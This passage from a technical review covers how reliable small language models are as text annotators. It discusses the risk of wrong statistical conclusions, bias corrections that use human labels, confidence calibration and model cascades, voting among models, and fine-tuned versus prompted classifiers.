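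| Qwen3 4B | 38% | 29% | 38% | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 30% | 34% | 6% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37% | 31% | 35% | 8% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 27% | 35% | 5% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 30% | 33% | 6% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 27% | 32% | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% | 49% |
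| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

Larger models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but most of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. For Llama, going from 1 to 8 billion lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by 14 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by another 5.

The models with 1 billion parameters had almost the same overall risk as random labels, but their errors are more harmful. Random labels nearly always lead to the conclusion that there is no difference. Labels from a 1-billion-parameter model lead to a false difference for more than a quarter of the hypotheses where none exists, and they reverse 16% of the true differences. Researchers are more likely to publish such results than a finding of no difference.

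The false positive rate hardly depends on model size. It was 26% for both the smallest and the largest Llama model, about five times the 5% that the significance level should allow. This is probably because the smallest models make so many random errors that differences of every kind disappear, while larger models make fewer errors, but those errors follow a pattern. In several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 score but purely random errors, which fits this explanation.

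High accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to a wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk of wrong conclusions. Passing Calderon and colleagues' test did not guarantee correct conclusions either, because the test measures how often a model errs, not whether it errs more often on one group than another.

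Many of the errors concern borderline results, where changing a few labels can move a p-value across 0.05, and close to that threshold the risk reached about 70%. The figures therefore do not mean that a third of published findings based on large models are false. Some of the small models' risk may also come from how the researchers obtained labels from the replies, since they allowed only 20 tokens per reply and found that larger models followed the instructions better. On the other hand, they removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

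A further danger, which the title refers to, is that a researcher could choose among the 18 models and their prompts to produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference exists, and to reverse 68% of the true differences. At least one wrong result is not surprising among around 100 combinations, but readers usually see only the combination that the researcher reports. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and publish the results for every combination they try.

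### What a sample of human labels can repair

Every remedy for biased results starts with a validation sample, a set of texts that people label as carefully as possible. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of it to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose among them, and 20–30% to measure the final error rates. With 500 labelled texts, that leaves only 100 to 150 for measuring error rates. If a tenth of those are positive, sensitivity is estimated from just 10 to 15 texts.

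Small samples are a serious problem for the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the shop estimated the specificity as 0.92 instead of the true 0.90, the corrected share would be 12.5% instead of 10%. If it estimated 0.88, the corrected share would be 7.4%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels differently. It starts from the share that people found in a random sample and adjusts it with the model's labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives this version:

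estimate = human share in sample + λ × (model's share in all other texts − model's share in sample)

Suppose people find faults in 11% of 200 randomly chosen reviews. The model marks 18% of the same reviews but 17% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many faults. The factor λ is the weight given to the model's labels, and its best value for this model is about 0.45. The estimate is then 11% + 0.45 × (17% − 18%) = 10.6%.

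The model's bias cancels out because it affects both of the model's shares equally. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however poor the model. A poor model contributes little. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. The table applies this rule to a true share of 10% and a very large collection of texts.

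| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported share | Human labels saved | Labels needed to match 200 without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.60 | 0.60 | 42% | 1% | 197 |
| The shop's model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 17% | 31% | 138 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.98 | 11% | 78% | 45 |

The margin of error is about 3.4 points when the shop combines 200 random human labels with its model, compared with 4.2 points for the human labels alone and 6.2 points for the older Rogan–Gladen correction. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore makes sense mainly when the validation sample is not random, for instance because the researcher included extra positive texts. Giving the model too much weight, as λ = 1 does here, would make the shop's estimate less precise than the human labels alone.

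For regressions, Naoki Egami and colleagues proposed design-based supervised learning in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). The researcher chooses texts for human labelling at random with a known probability, then replaces each label with a corrected value. In its simplest form, with model and human labels coded as 0 or 1, this is

corrected value = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of selection

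For texts that no person labelled, the second term is zero. If people label one text in 50 and find that the model wrongly marked a review as a fault, the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) × 50 = −49. This value makes no sense for a single review, but it accounts for similar errors among the 49 or so reviews that nobody checked. Averaged over many reviews, the errors cancel out, even if the model makes more of them for one brand. The method gave low bias and roughly correct confidence intervals on 18 tasks. It requires the whole collection of texts at the start, and it does not provide the right label for each text.

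A weak annotator makes these corrected values vary widely, because more of them contain large adjustments. The confidence intervals then become so wide that the study may detect nothing. Baumann and colleagues observed this when they compared 21 ways of using human labels. Adding human labels to the model's labels without a correction left false positives at 30–38%. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label the texts where the model is most likely to be wrong, reduced them to about 5% with 100 human labels. But the corrected methods missed true differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did.

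Analysing only the human labels worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, the false positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. The comparison is somewhat biased towards human labels, because many of the datasets contain only a few thousand texts and the 1,000 labels came from the same set that defined the right answer. In a collection of a million texts, a sample of 1,000 would miss more of the small differences that labelling every text could reveal. When very few human labels were available, adding labels from a strong model lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion.

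Before labelling the full collection with a small model, a user can work out which case applies by roughly estimating *R*² from 200 randomly chosen texts with human labels. If *R*² is close to zero, the human labels alone will give nearly the same precision, and it is better to label more texts by hand or test a stronger model. If it is 0.3 or more, the small model's labels are worth using with a correction. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) suggests also keeping the model's probability for each label, not just the top label, because this can make the corrected estimates more precise.

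## Confidence scores and passing hard items to a larger model

A model's probabilities can also help a user decide which labels to trust. If a small model is nearly always right when it is confident, the user can keep those labels and pass the other texts to a larger model or a person. Researchers call this a cascade. It works only if the confident labels are more accurate than the rest, and the most common measure of confidence doesn't show whether they are.

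### Calibration and ranking

The common measure is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

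A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence ranks answers no better than chance.

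Suppose two models each label 1,000 reviews and get 700 right.

| Model | Confidence | Reviews | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 |
| B | 0.99 | 600 | 570 |
| B | 0.80 | 400 | 130 |

Model A has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, while model B has an ECE of 0.21 and an AUROC of 0.86. If the shop can check 400 reviews, model A's confidence scores don't help it choose which ones, and a random 400 would contain about 120 of the 300 errors. The 400 reviews to which model B assigns its lower confidence score contain 270 errors.

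The shop could easily repair model B's calibration by labelling a sample and replacing each confidence value with the accuracy measured for that value, 0.95 or 0.325. No similar replacement can help model A, which gives every text the same confidence. Temperature scaling, a common repair, fits a single number, the temperature *T*, on labelled texts. It divides the model's raw scores by *T* before turning them into probabilities. For the battery review, *T* = 2 would change 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.60 and 0.40 without changing the preferred label.

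### Asking, sampling and reading token probabilities

A user can get a confidence score in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model for a percentage, or for a phrase on a scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". The second is to run the same prompt several times with some randomness and take the share of replies that agree. The third is to read the probability the model assigns to the label's tokens. A variant of this, called P(True), shows the model its own answer and reads the probability that it calls the answer true.

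In Cook and Song's tests, token probabilities were best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.57 for ten repeated samples. Confidence phrases had the lowest average ECE, 0.150, but they allow only five values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. Choosing a method by ECE alone would therefore lead to a poor choice for a cascade.

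Sampling measures confidence poorly partly because the researchers used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. A model that gives two labels probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 then picks the first 94% of the time, and all ten samples agree on it more than half the time. Sampling therefore often gives a doubtful answer a confidence of 1.0, and it takes ten times the computation.

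Larger models don't always have better confidence scores. Gemma 4 31B was the most accurate open model in the study, but Qwen3.5 9B had the best-calibrated token probabilities, with an ECE of 0.053.

Ibrahim and Zaki had no token probabilities for their 19 language models, so they asked each one for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 5 did well, with a median ECE of 0.066 over 15 tasks, while Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 0.285. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative number for 55% of the texts, apparently in place of an estimate. Stated confidence is therefore usable from some of the strongest models, but anyone who runs an open model locally can read its token probabilities and has little reason to ask for a score.

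### Decision models

Decision models, which choose among listed options without writing text, return these probabilities as their normal output. TypeSafe released the first commercial one, Jev, in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives its price as $0.042 per million input tokens and its response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reported a rival from Microsoft a month later.

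TypeSafe calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The aim, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, is for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time. The company has not published the reward, the training data or the design. For *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) sent Jev 10,000 requests and inferred that it reads its probabilities from inside a pretrained language model, but this is an outsider's guess.

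More is known about the open 0.6-billion-parameter decision model built on Qwen3, whose reward is the outcome minus the probability of the chosen option. If training draws each option from the model's own probabilities, the average update to the weights follows

Σₖ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ) ∇*p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability the model gives to option *k*, *q*ₖ is how often that option is right for similar texts, and ∇*p*ₖ is the weight change that would raise *p*ₖ fastest. This update reduces the squared gap between *p* and *q*. A model that can't distinguish easy texts from hard ones does best by giving them all the same average confidence, as model A does, so the training rewards good calibration even when the model has learned little about the task.

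Special training may not be necessary at all. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, used ordinary option-letter scoring and temperature scaling on unmodified open models. On their own test of 2,352 questions, which combines accuracy and calibration in a score out of 100, Gemma 4 31B reached 79.6 and Jev 80.1. The researchers then trained small add-on weights, known as LoRA adapters, on 261,561 questions. The training target for most questions included the probabilities of a larger or similar-sized teacher model, and the loss was cross-entropy:

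loss = − Σₖ targetₖ × ln *p*ₖ

This raised Gemma's score to 89.0. The improvement on new tasks is probably smaller, because some training questions came from the same code as some test questions, and the teacher helped check the test's labels. On public datasets, the trained models were only about as accurate and well calibrated as Jev.

Training matters more for very small models, though mainly for their calibration. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, scored numbered options on 231 public questions. Without training, ECE was 0.057 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.278 for Qwen3-0.6B. Fine-tuning cut the smaller model's ECE to 0.118, but the model answered only three more questions correctly.

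A developer's training cannot guarantee that a model's confidence scores will be calibrated on a user's texts. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, points out that Jev gives every company the same probability for the same message, but a message that looks 70% likely to be spam may be spam more often at one company than at another. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev was right on 97.5% of the messages where its confidence was 1.0, but on only 44% where it was between 0.6 and 0.7. Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

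### A low calibration error from a weak model

The 0.6B decision model resembles model A. In Ibrahim and Zaki's tests, its median ECE was 0.128, better than Jev's 0.157, but its median macro-F1 was worse, at 0.361 against 0.581. On a task about the role of comments in Reddit discussions, it was right on 29% of the texts and had an ECE of 0.041. Verdict, an even smaller decision model with 0.15 billion parameters, was right on 1.9% of the texts in the Indian English task but had an ECE of 0.086, because its confidence was also low.

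To measure ranking, the researchers sorted the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy as they kept more and more of them. Jev scored 0.775 and the 0.6B model 0.505. They conclude that the small model's confidence has almost no ranking value. Unlike AUROC, however, this measure also depends on accuracy, so a model with uninformative confidence would score the same as its accuracy. Some of the gap therefore comes from the small model's lower accuracy.

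The next table, which is closer to what a user of a cascade needs, shows the median share of texts with a confidence of at least 0.9 and the median accuracy on those texts. The confidence scores come from the text output of Gemma and Claude and from the probabilities returned by the other models.

| Model | ECE | Texts at 0.9 or above | Accuracy on those texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B decision model | 0.128 | 0.0% | 62.5% |
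| decider 2B | 0.134 | 3.4% | 78.0% |
| Kev 4B | 0.171 | 3.1% | 89.1% |
| SemIf 4B | 0.217 | 26.4% | 68.2% |
| Kev 9B | 0.173 | 1.0% | 98.6% |
| Nimble 9B | 0.248 | 52.4% | 69.0% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.285 | 81.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9% | 86.2% |

With a confidence threshold of 0.9, the small open models either passed nearly every text to the larger model or kept many wrong labels. Kev 4B and Kev 9B were very accurate on the few texts they kept, so a lower threshold might suit them. The right threshold depends on the model and the task, so a user has to find it by testing on labelled texts.

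### What a cascade costs and gains

Let *c* be the share of texts for which the user keeps the small model's label. Then

accuracy = *c* × small model's accuracy on kept texts + (1 − *c*) × large model's accuracy on passed texts

cost per text = small model's cost + (1 − *c*) × large model's cost

The small model reads every text, so its cost applies to all of them. Suppose it costs $0.05 per 1,000 reviews and the large model costs $1.00. The small model keeps 60% of the reviews and classifies 90% of those correctly. It passes the other 40% to the large model, and would have been right on half of them. The large model is right on 70% of the reviews passed to it, and would be right on 91% of the ones the small model keeps.

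| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 74.0% | $0.05 |
| Large model alone | 82.6% | $1.00 |
| Cascade | 82.0% | $0.45 |
| Cascade with uninformative confidence | 77.4% | $0.45 |

The cascade saves more than half the cost and loses 0.6 points of accuracy. In the last row, the small model has the same overall accuracy but keeps a random 60% of the reviews, which lowers the cascade's accuracy by another 4.6 points. A common planning mistake is to apply the large model's overall accuracy of 82.6% to the passed reviews. Those reviews are harder than average, so the resulting estimate of 87% for the cascade is too high.

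A cascade can beat the large model only if the small model is more accurate than the large one on the texts it keeps. This is possible even when the small model is worse overall, if the two models make different mistakes.

### Jev with three larger models

Ibrahim and Zaki measured this by passing Jev's less confident answers to three other models. The accuracies are medians over the 15 tasks. Jev alone reached 61.0%.

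| Larger model | Larger model alone | Cascade | Cascade's cost compared with larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.8% | 67.4% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.6% | 63.8% | about half or more |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.2% | 63.9% | 27% |

Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 texts and Gemma $0.055, so running Jev on every text already costs about half as much as running Gemma on every text. Passing only the hard texts to Gemma therefore saves less than three cents per 1,000 texts compared with using Gemma for all of them, and accuracy is the better reason to combine these two models.

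The gains of 1.2 and 1.7 points are small, however. Each task had at most 500 texts, and the researchers tried six thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring. The Gemini result is more useful than the exact ranking because it shows that a cascade can keep nearly all of a stronger model's accuracy at about half the cost. But this result comes from Jev, whose size is unknown, so it may not hold for an open model with 1 or 4 billion parameters.

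A user without access to a larger model can pass the hard texts back to the same model with reasoning switched on. Geuter and colleagues' software supports this, allowing up to 512 tokens of reasoning when confidence is low. Li and Wagle found that reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 81.4% to 94.8% on their 231 questions, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of those questions require several steps, so the gain would probably be smaller for ordinary topic or sentiment classification.

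### Confident and wrong about empathy

One task in Ibrahim and Zaki's study was to rate the empathy in replies from a peer-support forum on three levels. Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 78% of the texts, but only 38% of those answers were right, barely above its 37% accuracy on all the texts. A cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have kept those answers and passed only the other 22% of the texts to a larger model.

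Passing more texts to a stronger model would not have helped. Claude Opus 5, the best-calibrated model overall, classified 39% of the texts correctly and had an ECE of 0.514, nearly as bad as Jev's 0.538. None of the 19 language models had a macro-F1 above 0.314, while random guessing scores 0.333. But RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on labelled examples in 2023, reached 0.716. The texts evidently contain enough information to predict the labels, so the prompt probably did not make clear what the annotators meant by each level of empathy. If so, high confidence means only that a reply fits the model's interpretation of the labels.

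The researchers had expected Jev's calibration to be worse on Indian English, but its ECE there was 0.063, the lowest of the 22 models in the main comparison, and 92% of its confident answers were right. Good calibration on one task therefore doesn't predict good calibration on another. Checking just 20 confident answers can catch a failure as large as the one on empathy, since about 17 should be right if the true accuracy is 85%, but only about 8 if it is 38%.

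### Voting among small models

Several small models can also provide a confidence score by voting. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, built a system called AutoAnnotator on this idea. A large model first picks three small classifiers from a public collection. Each classifier labels every text, and the system measures their disagreement:

disagreement = 1 − votes for the most popular label / number of models

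With three models, disagreement is 0 if all agree, 1/3 if two agree and 2/3 if none do. The system keeps the majority label when disagreement is below a threshold and otherwise sends the text to the large model. After every 2,000 hard texts, the system trains the small classifiers on the large model's answers.

With GPT-3.5-turbo as the large model, AutoAnnotator cost 74% less than GPT-3.5-turbo alone. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.6% on three datasets of toxic comments and from 69.1% to 73.1% on three sentiment datasets. However, the best of the three sentiment classifiers scored 72.7% without any calls to a large model. The full system therefore improved on the best single classifier by only 0.4 points on sentiment, compared with nearly 14 points on toxic comments. The classifiers had 67 to 125 million parameters, and their developers had already trained them for these kinds of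 task, so the results don't show how well prompted small models would do in their place.

Lu and colleagues tested majority voting among seven prompted open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On sentiment, the vote scored 56.1%, which was better than the models' average of 47.6% but far below the 69.3% of the best model, Qwen2.5-7B. On toxic comments, the vote scored 73.0% and the best model 73.8%. A majority vote counts weak models' answers as much as strong ones', and a user who has labelled texts can use them to pick the best model instead.

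Even equally good models gain little from voting if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models are each right on 70% of reviews and have two labels to choose from. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Now suppose that all three models get the same 20% of the reviews wrong, perhaps because none of them applies the shop's rule about product complaints. On the other 80%, each model is right 87.5% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 70%.

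| Errors | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 78.4% | 37% | 93% |
| Partly shared | 76.6% | 74% | 73% |
| Identical | 70.0% | 100% | 70% |

When the models share some of their errors, voting still improves accuracy by almost seven points, but agreement becomes a poor sign that a label is correct. The cascade never passes the misleading reviews to the larger model, because the models voting on them agree.

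Adding more classifiers to the vote doesn't solve this problem. On one sentiment dataset, AutoAnnotator's accuracy was 73.3% with two classifiers, 78.6% with three, and 76.3% with four or five. The peak at three may be partly chance, since changing the number of hard texts between training rounds moved accuracy by a similar amount with no clear pattern. Before paying for several models, a user can run them on a few hundred labelled texts and count how often they get the same ones wrong. If the models share most errors, a better label definition or a single stronger model is likely to help more than adding another model to the vote.

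## Fine-tuned small models, other small classifiers and cost

AutoAnnotator relied on small classifiers that developers had already fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples of one task. It takes more work than writing a prompt, but the resulting model can be more accurate and much cheaper to run.

### What training changes that a prompt cannot

A prompt can only describe the shop's rule that any complaint about the product makes a review "negative". Fine-tuning shows the model hundreds of reviews to which people have applied the rule, including cases that nobody thought to write down. In the simplest set-up, the developer replaces the part of the model that predicts the next token with one list of weights, *w*, for each label. After each training text, the lists change by

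change in *w*ₖ = learning rate × (*y*ₖ − *p*ₖ) × *h*

Here *h* is the model's list of features for the text, *p*ₖ is the probability it gave to label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 for the gold label and 0 for the others. For the battery review, the model gave "negative" 0.70 and "positive" 0.30. Training therefore adds *h*, multiplied by 0.30 and the learning rate, to the weights for "negative" and subtracts the same amount from the weights for "positive". Training usually also adjusts the weights that produce *h*, so the model can learn to separate complaints about a product from complaints about a shop.

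A model with one output per label can't give an invalid reply. Developers can also keep the language model's original output layer, train the model to answer with a label, often through LoRA adapters, and read the label's probability as before. Both methods tie the model to one set of conventions. If the shop changes its rule, developers can update a prompt with one new sentence, but a fine-tuned model needs new labels and another round of training.

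### Gemma 4 E2B at Airbnb

*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026), an industry paper, describes a classifier that screens content on Airbnb for breaches of its policy on transparent pricing and payment. The classifier handles thousands of requests a minute and must return each score within 200 milliseconds, because the content can't appear until the check is done.

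With a prompt of about 400 words, Gemma 4 E2B reached an F1 of 0.563 on 10,000 test examples. After fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of the company's own examples, it reached 0.902, on par with the best proprietary models. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, and 99% of scores arrived within about 85 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900 milliseconds at the median and sometimes several seconds.

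Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a 2,700-word prompt that described each kind of violation, with worked examples and common false alarms. With this prompt, the proprietary models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model. The models fast enough for the job gained only a little and stayed far behind. The longer instructions evidently contained useful information that the small models couldn't fully use.

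Part of the comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it returns a probability, so the researchers could try every threshold and report the best F1. Most of the proprietary models returned only a verdict. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88, and the only way to trade recall for precision was to rewrite the prompt. An adjustable threshold is also useful in practice, since a false alarm here blocks a legitimate listing or message. The models ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

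However, this result comes from one private task that outsiders can't rerun. Few users have hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and the result doesn't show how the model would have done with 500.

### Does fine-tuning still win in 2026?

In 2024, Martin Bucher and Marco Martini found that small fine-tuned models clearly beat zero-shot prompting of the ChatGPT and Claude models of the time. Prompted models have improved greatly since then, but fine-tuning is still competitive. Ibrahim and Zaki compared their 2026 results with those of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large from 2023, an encoder with about 355 million parameters. RoBERTa-large had a higher macro-F1 than the best zero-shot model for each task on 9 of 17 social science tasks. A user has to choose one model in advance, and RoBERTa-large beat Gemma 4 31B on 11 of the 17.

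| Task | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Best zero-shot model of 2026 | Gemma 4 31B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.716 | 0.314 | 0.252 |
| Emotion | 0.716 | 0.619 | 0.449 |
| Politeness | 0.758 | 0.678 | 0.640 |
| Figurative language | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.882 |
| Misinformation | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.804 |
| Change in word meaning | 0.623 | 0.849 | 0.705 |
| Stance | 0.361 | 0.758 | 0.642 |
| Features of Indian English | 0.030 | 0.640 | 0.548 |

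The last two rows show the risk of fine-tuning. Random guessing would score 0.333 on stance and 0.033 on Indian English, so the model learned almost nothing from fine-tuning on these tasks. Large prompted models rarely fail this completely.

The type of task also mattered in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025), which compared fine-tuned versions of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, with nine prompted models on texts in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. In classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most prompted models equalled or beat the fine-tuned one, which was trained on 13,000 examples. In classifying the genre of web pages and the topics of news and speeches, the fine-tuned models beat most of the prompted ones. Averaged over all 14 test sets, the fine-tuned models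 ranked third of ten, behind GPT-5 and GPT-4o and ahead of every open-weight model.

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues attribute the split to the labels, since sentiment is a broad notion that a language model already has, while written guidelines define the genres and policy topics. The genre result for the South Slavic languages probably overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because the researchers removed difficult pages from those test sets but not from the English one.

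### Why a prompt falls short of a trained classifier

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested this explanation more widely. They took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's predictor with the decision model Jev, keeping the paper's test data and measure. Jev received the paper's label definitions but no labelled examples. It equalled or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all 8 test sets where the published method had not learned from the paper's own labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had.

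Success also depended on the number of labels. Jev succeeded on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with more than 300. The researchers deliberately picked many hard cases, so the success rate would probably be higher in an ordinary sample of tasks.

For each of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short, they assigned one main cause:

| Main cause | Test sets |
|---|---|
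| An annotation convention that the label name does not state | 18 |
| Too many labels that the model knows only by name | 4 |
| Probabilities too coarse for the method | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 11 |

In one dataset of hateful posts, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label in its literal sense and gave it to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. The same weakness appeared with strikes and protests, but here even the published definitions don't mention the annotators' convention, so a careful reader of the prompt would miss it too.

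Writing the missing conventions into the prompt raised Jev's score by 2.5 points on average, a real gain but much smaller than the 14.4 points that a full search for better questions added. Some conventions may be hard to put into words, and some of the gap must have causes other than missing conventions. The classification of causes also depends partly on judgement, since a language model drafted it and one of the researchers checked it.

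### What 500 labels can buy

Šuppa and Kopčan then measured how much of the gap between a bare prompt and the published method a user could close with 500 training labels and a separate validation set:

share of gap closed = (new score − prompt-only score) / (published score − prompt-only score)

On a task that classifies social media posts by stance, for instance, Jev scored 60.7 with a prompt, while the published method scored 81.2. A fine-tuned encoder scored 69.8, which closes 44% of the gap (9.1 of 20.5 points). The next table gives medians over 13 such comparisons.

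| Method | Cost of building it | Gap closed | Reached the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting Jev's preference among labels | $0.04 | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Searching for better questions to ask Jev | $1.66 | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning an encoder | 0.37 GPU-hours | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 1.03 GPU-hours | 97% | 6 of 13 |

The search for better questions works somewhat like training. A language model writes many variants of the question, and Jev answers each one for 400 labelled texts. Software fits a small logistic regression that predicts the gold label from Jev's probabilities, and keeps the questions that best predict the label. The language model then receives the worst errors and writes new variants. Jev's weights never change, but the regression learns the annotators' habits from the labels.

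With so few labels, the larger model was clearly the better one to fine-tune. Qwen3.8-27B is not a small model by the definition used here, and training it took up to 56 gigabytes of GPU memory. The encoders were less reliable. On a task about the order of events in news stories, the fine-tuned encoder scored 30.8, while Jev scored 54.4 with no labels.

Other studies suggest that the number of labels needed varies widely. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that a fine-tuned model needs about 100 labelled examples on average to match a prompted one, but can need thousands to beat zero-shot prompting on two-class tasks. With few labels, it can be safer to freeze the model's weights and train only a simple classifier on its features.

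In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) sorted public objections to the choice of a nuclear waste site in Germany into 14 categories. They had 189 training texts, or about 14 per category. A logistic regression on sentence embeddings, the numerical summaries that a small pretrained model produces, was more accurate than every zero-shot language model they tried and used a small fraction of the energy. Those language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current one might do better. But anyone who has labelled a few hundred texts to test a prompt can train such a classifier in seconds and compare the two.

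### Small classifiers that need no labels

Besides prompted language models, three other kinds of small model can classify a text without any labelled texts, by matching it to a description of each label.

- An **entailment model** judges whether one sentence follows from another. The software turns each label into a sentence, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is negative", and picks the one that follows most strongly from the text.
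- An **embedding model** turns the text and each label description into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. The software picks the label with the highest cosine similarity, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).
- A **reranker** comes from search engines, where it scores how relevant a document is to a query. For classification, the text serves as the query and the label descriptions as the documents.

An entailment model or a reranker slows down as labels are added because it processes the text separately with each one. Labelling a million bank enquiries with 77 categories therefore takes 77 million passes. An embedding model processes each enquiry once and each of the 77 label descriptions once, so it is the natural choice for long label lists and tight time limits, provided the descriptions differ clearly. It is a poor fit for a rule with exceptions because it never processes the text and the label together.

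Aarab found that entailment models of a few hundred million parameters were about as good as Qwen3-8B at sentiment but much weaker at topics, so they suit tasks with two or three broad labels. Rerankers were the most accurate overall. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker had an average macro-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best prompted language model. The 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 0.61 and Gemma-3-1b averaged 0.36, so a reranker is a much better option for someone limited to models of 1 billion parameters or less.

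Option letters probably lowered the language models' accuracy somewhat here, so the larger ones might match or beat the rerankers with label names. Short label descriptions also give a language model little chance to use its main advantage, the ability to follow longer instructions.

### Training a small model on a large model's labels

If human labels are too expensive, a large model can label the training texts instead. The news-topic classifier in the South Slavic comparison learned this way, without any manually labelled data. The steps are simple:

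1. People label a few hundred texts, which serve only for testing.
2. The user tries several large models and prompts on some of these texts and picks the best combination.
3. The chosen model, the teacher, labels thousands of other texts.
4. A small model, the student, trains on these labels.
5. The user tests the student on human-labelled texts that played no part in step 2.

Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, used Llama 3.3 70B to label 11,451 tweets as relevant or irrelevant to a concrete cyber threat. At the price they report, this cost about 45 cents. They trained four encoders on these labels and, separately, on 1,497 labels from human experts. The encoders had F1 scores of 0.924 to 0.933 with the Llama labels and 0.935 to 0.954 with the human labels, even though there were only about an eighth as many human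 labels. Three of the four encoders did worse when trained on a mixture of both than on the human labels alone.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for model-made labels in detecting hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The table gives the macro-F1 of four encoders on comments that several people had labelled.

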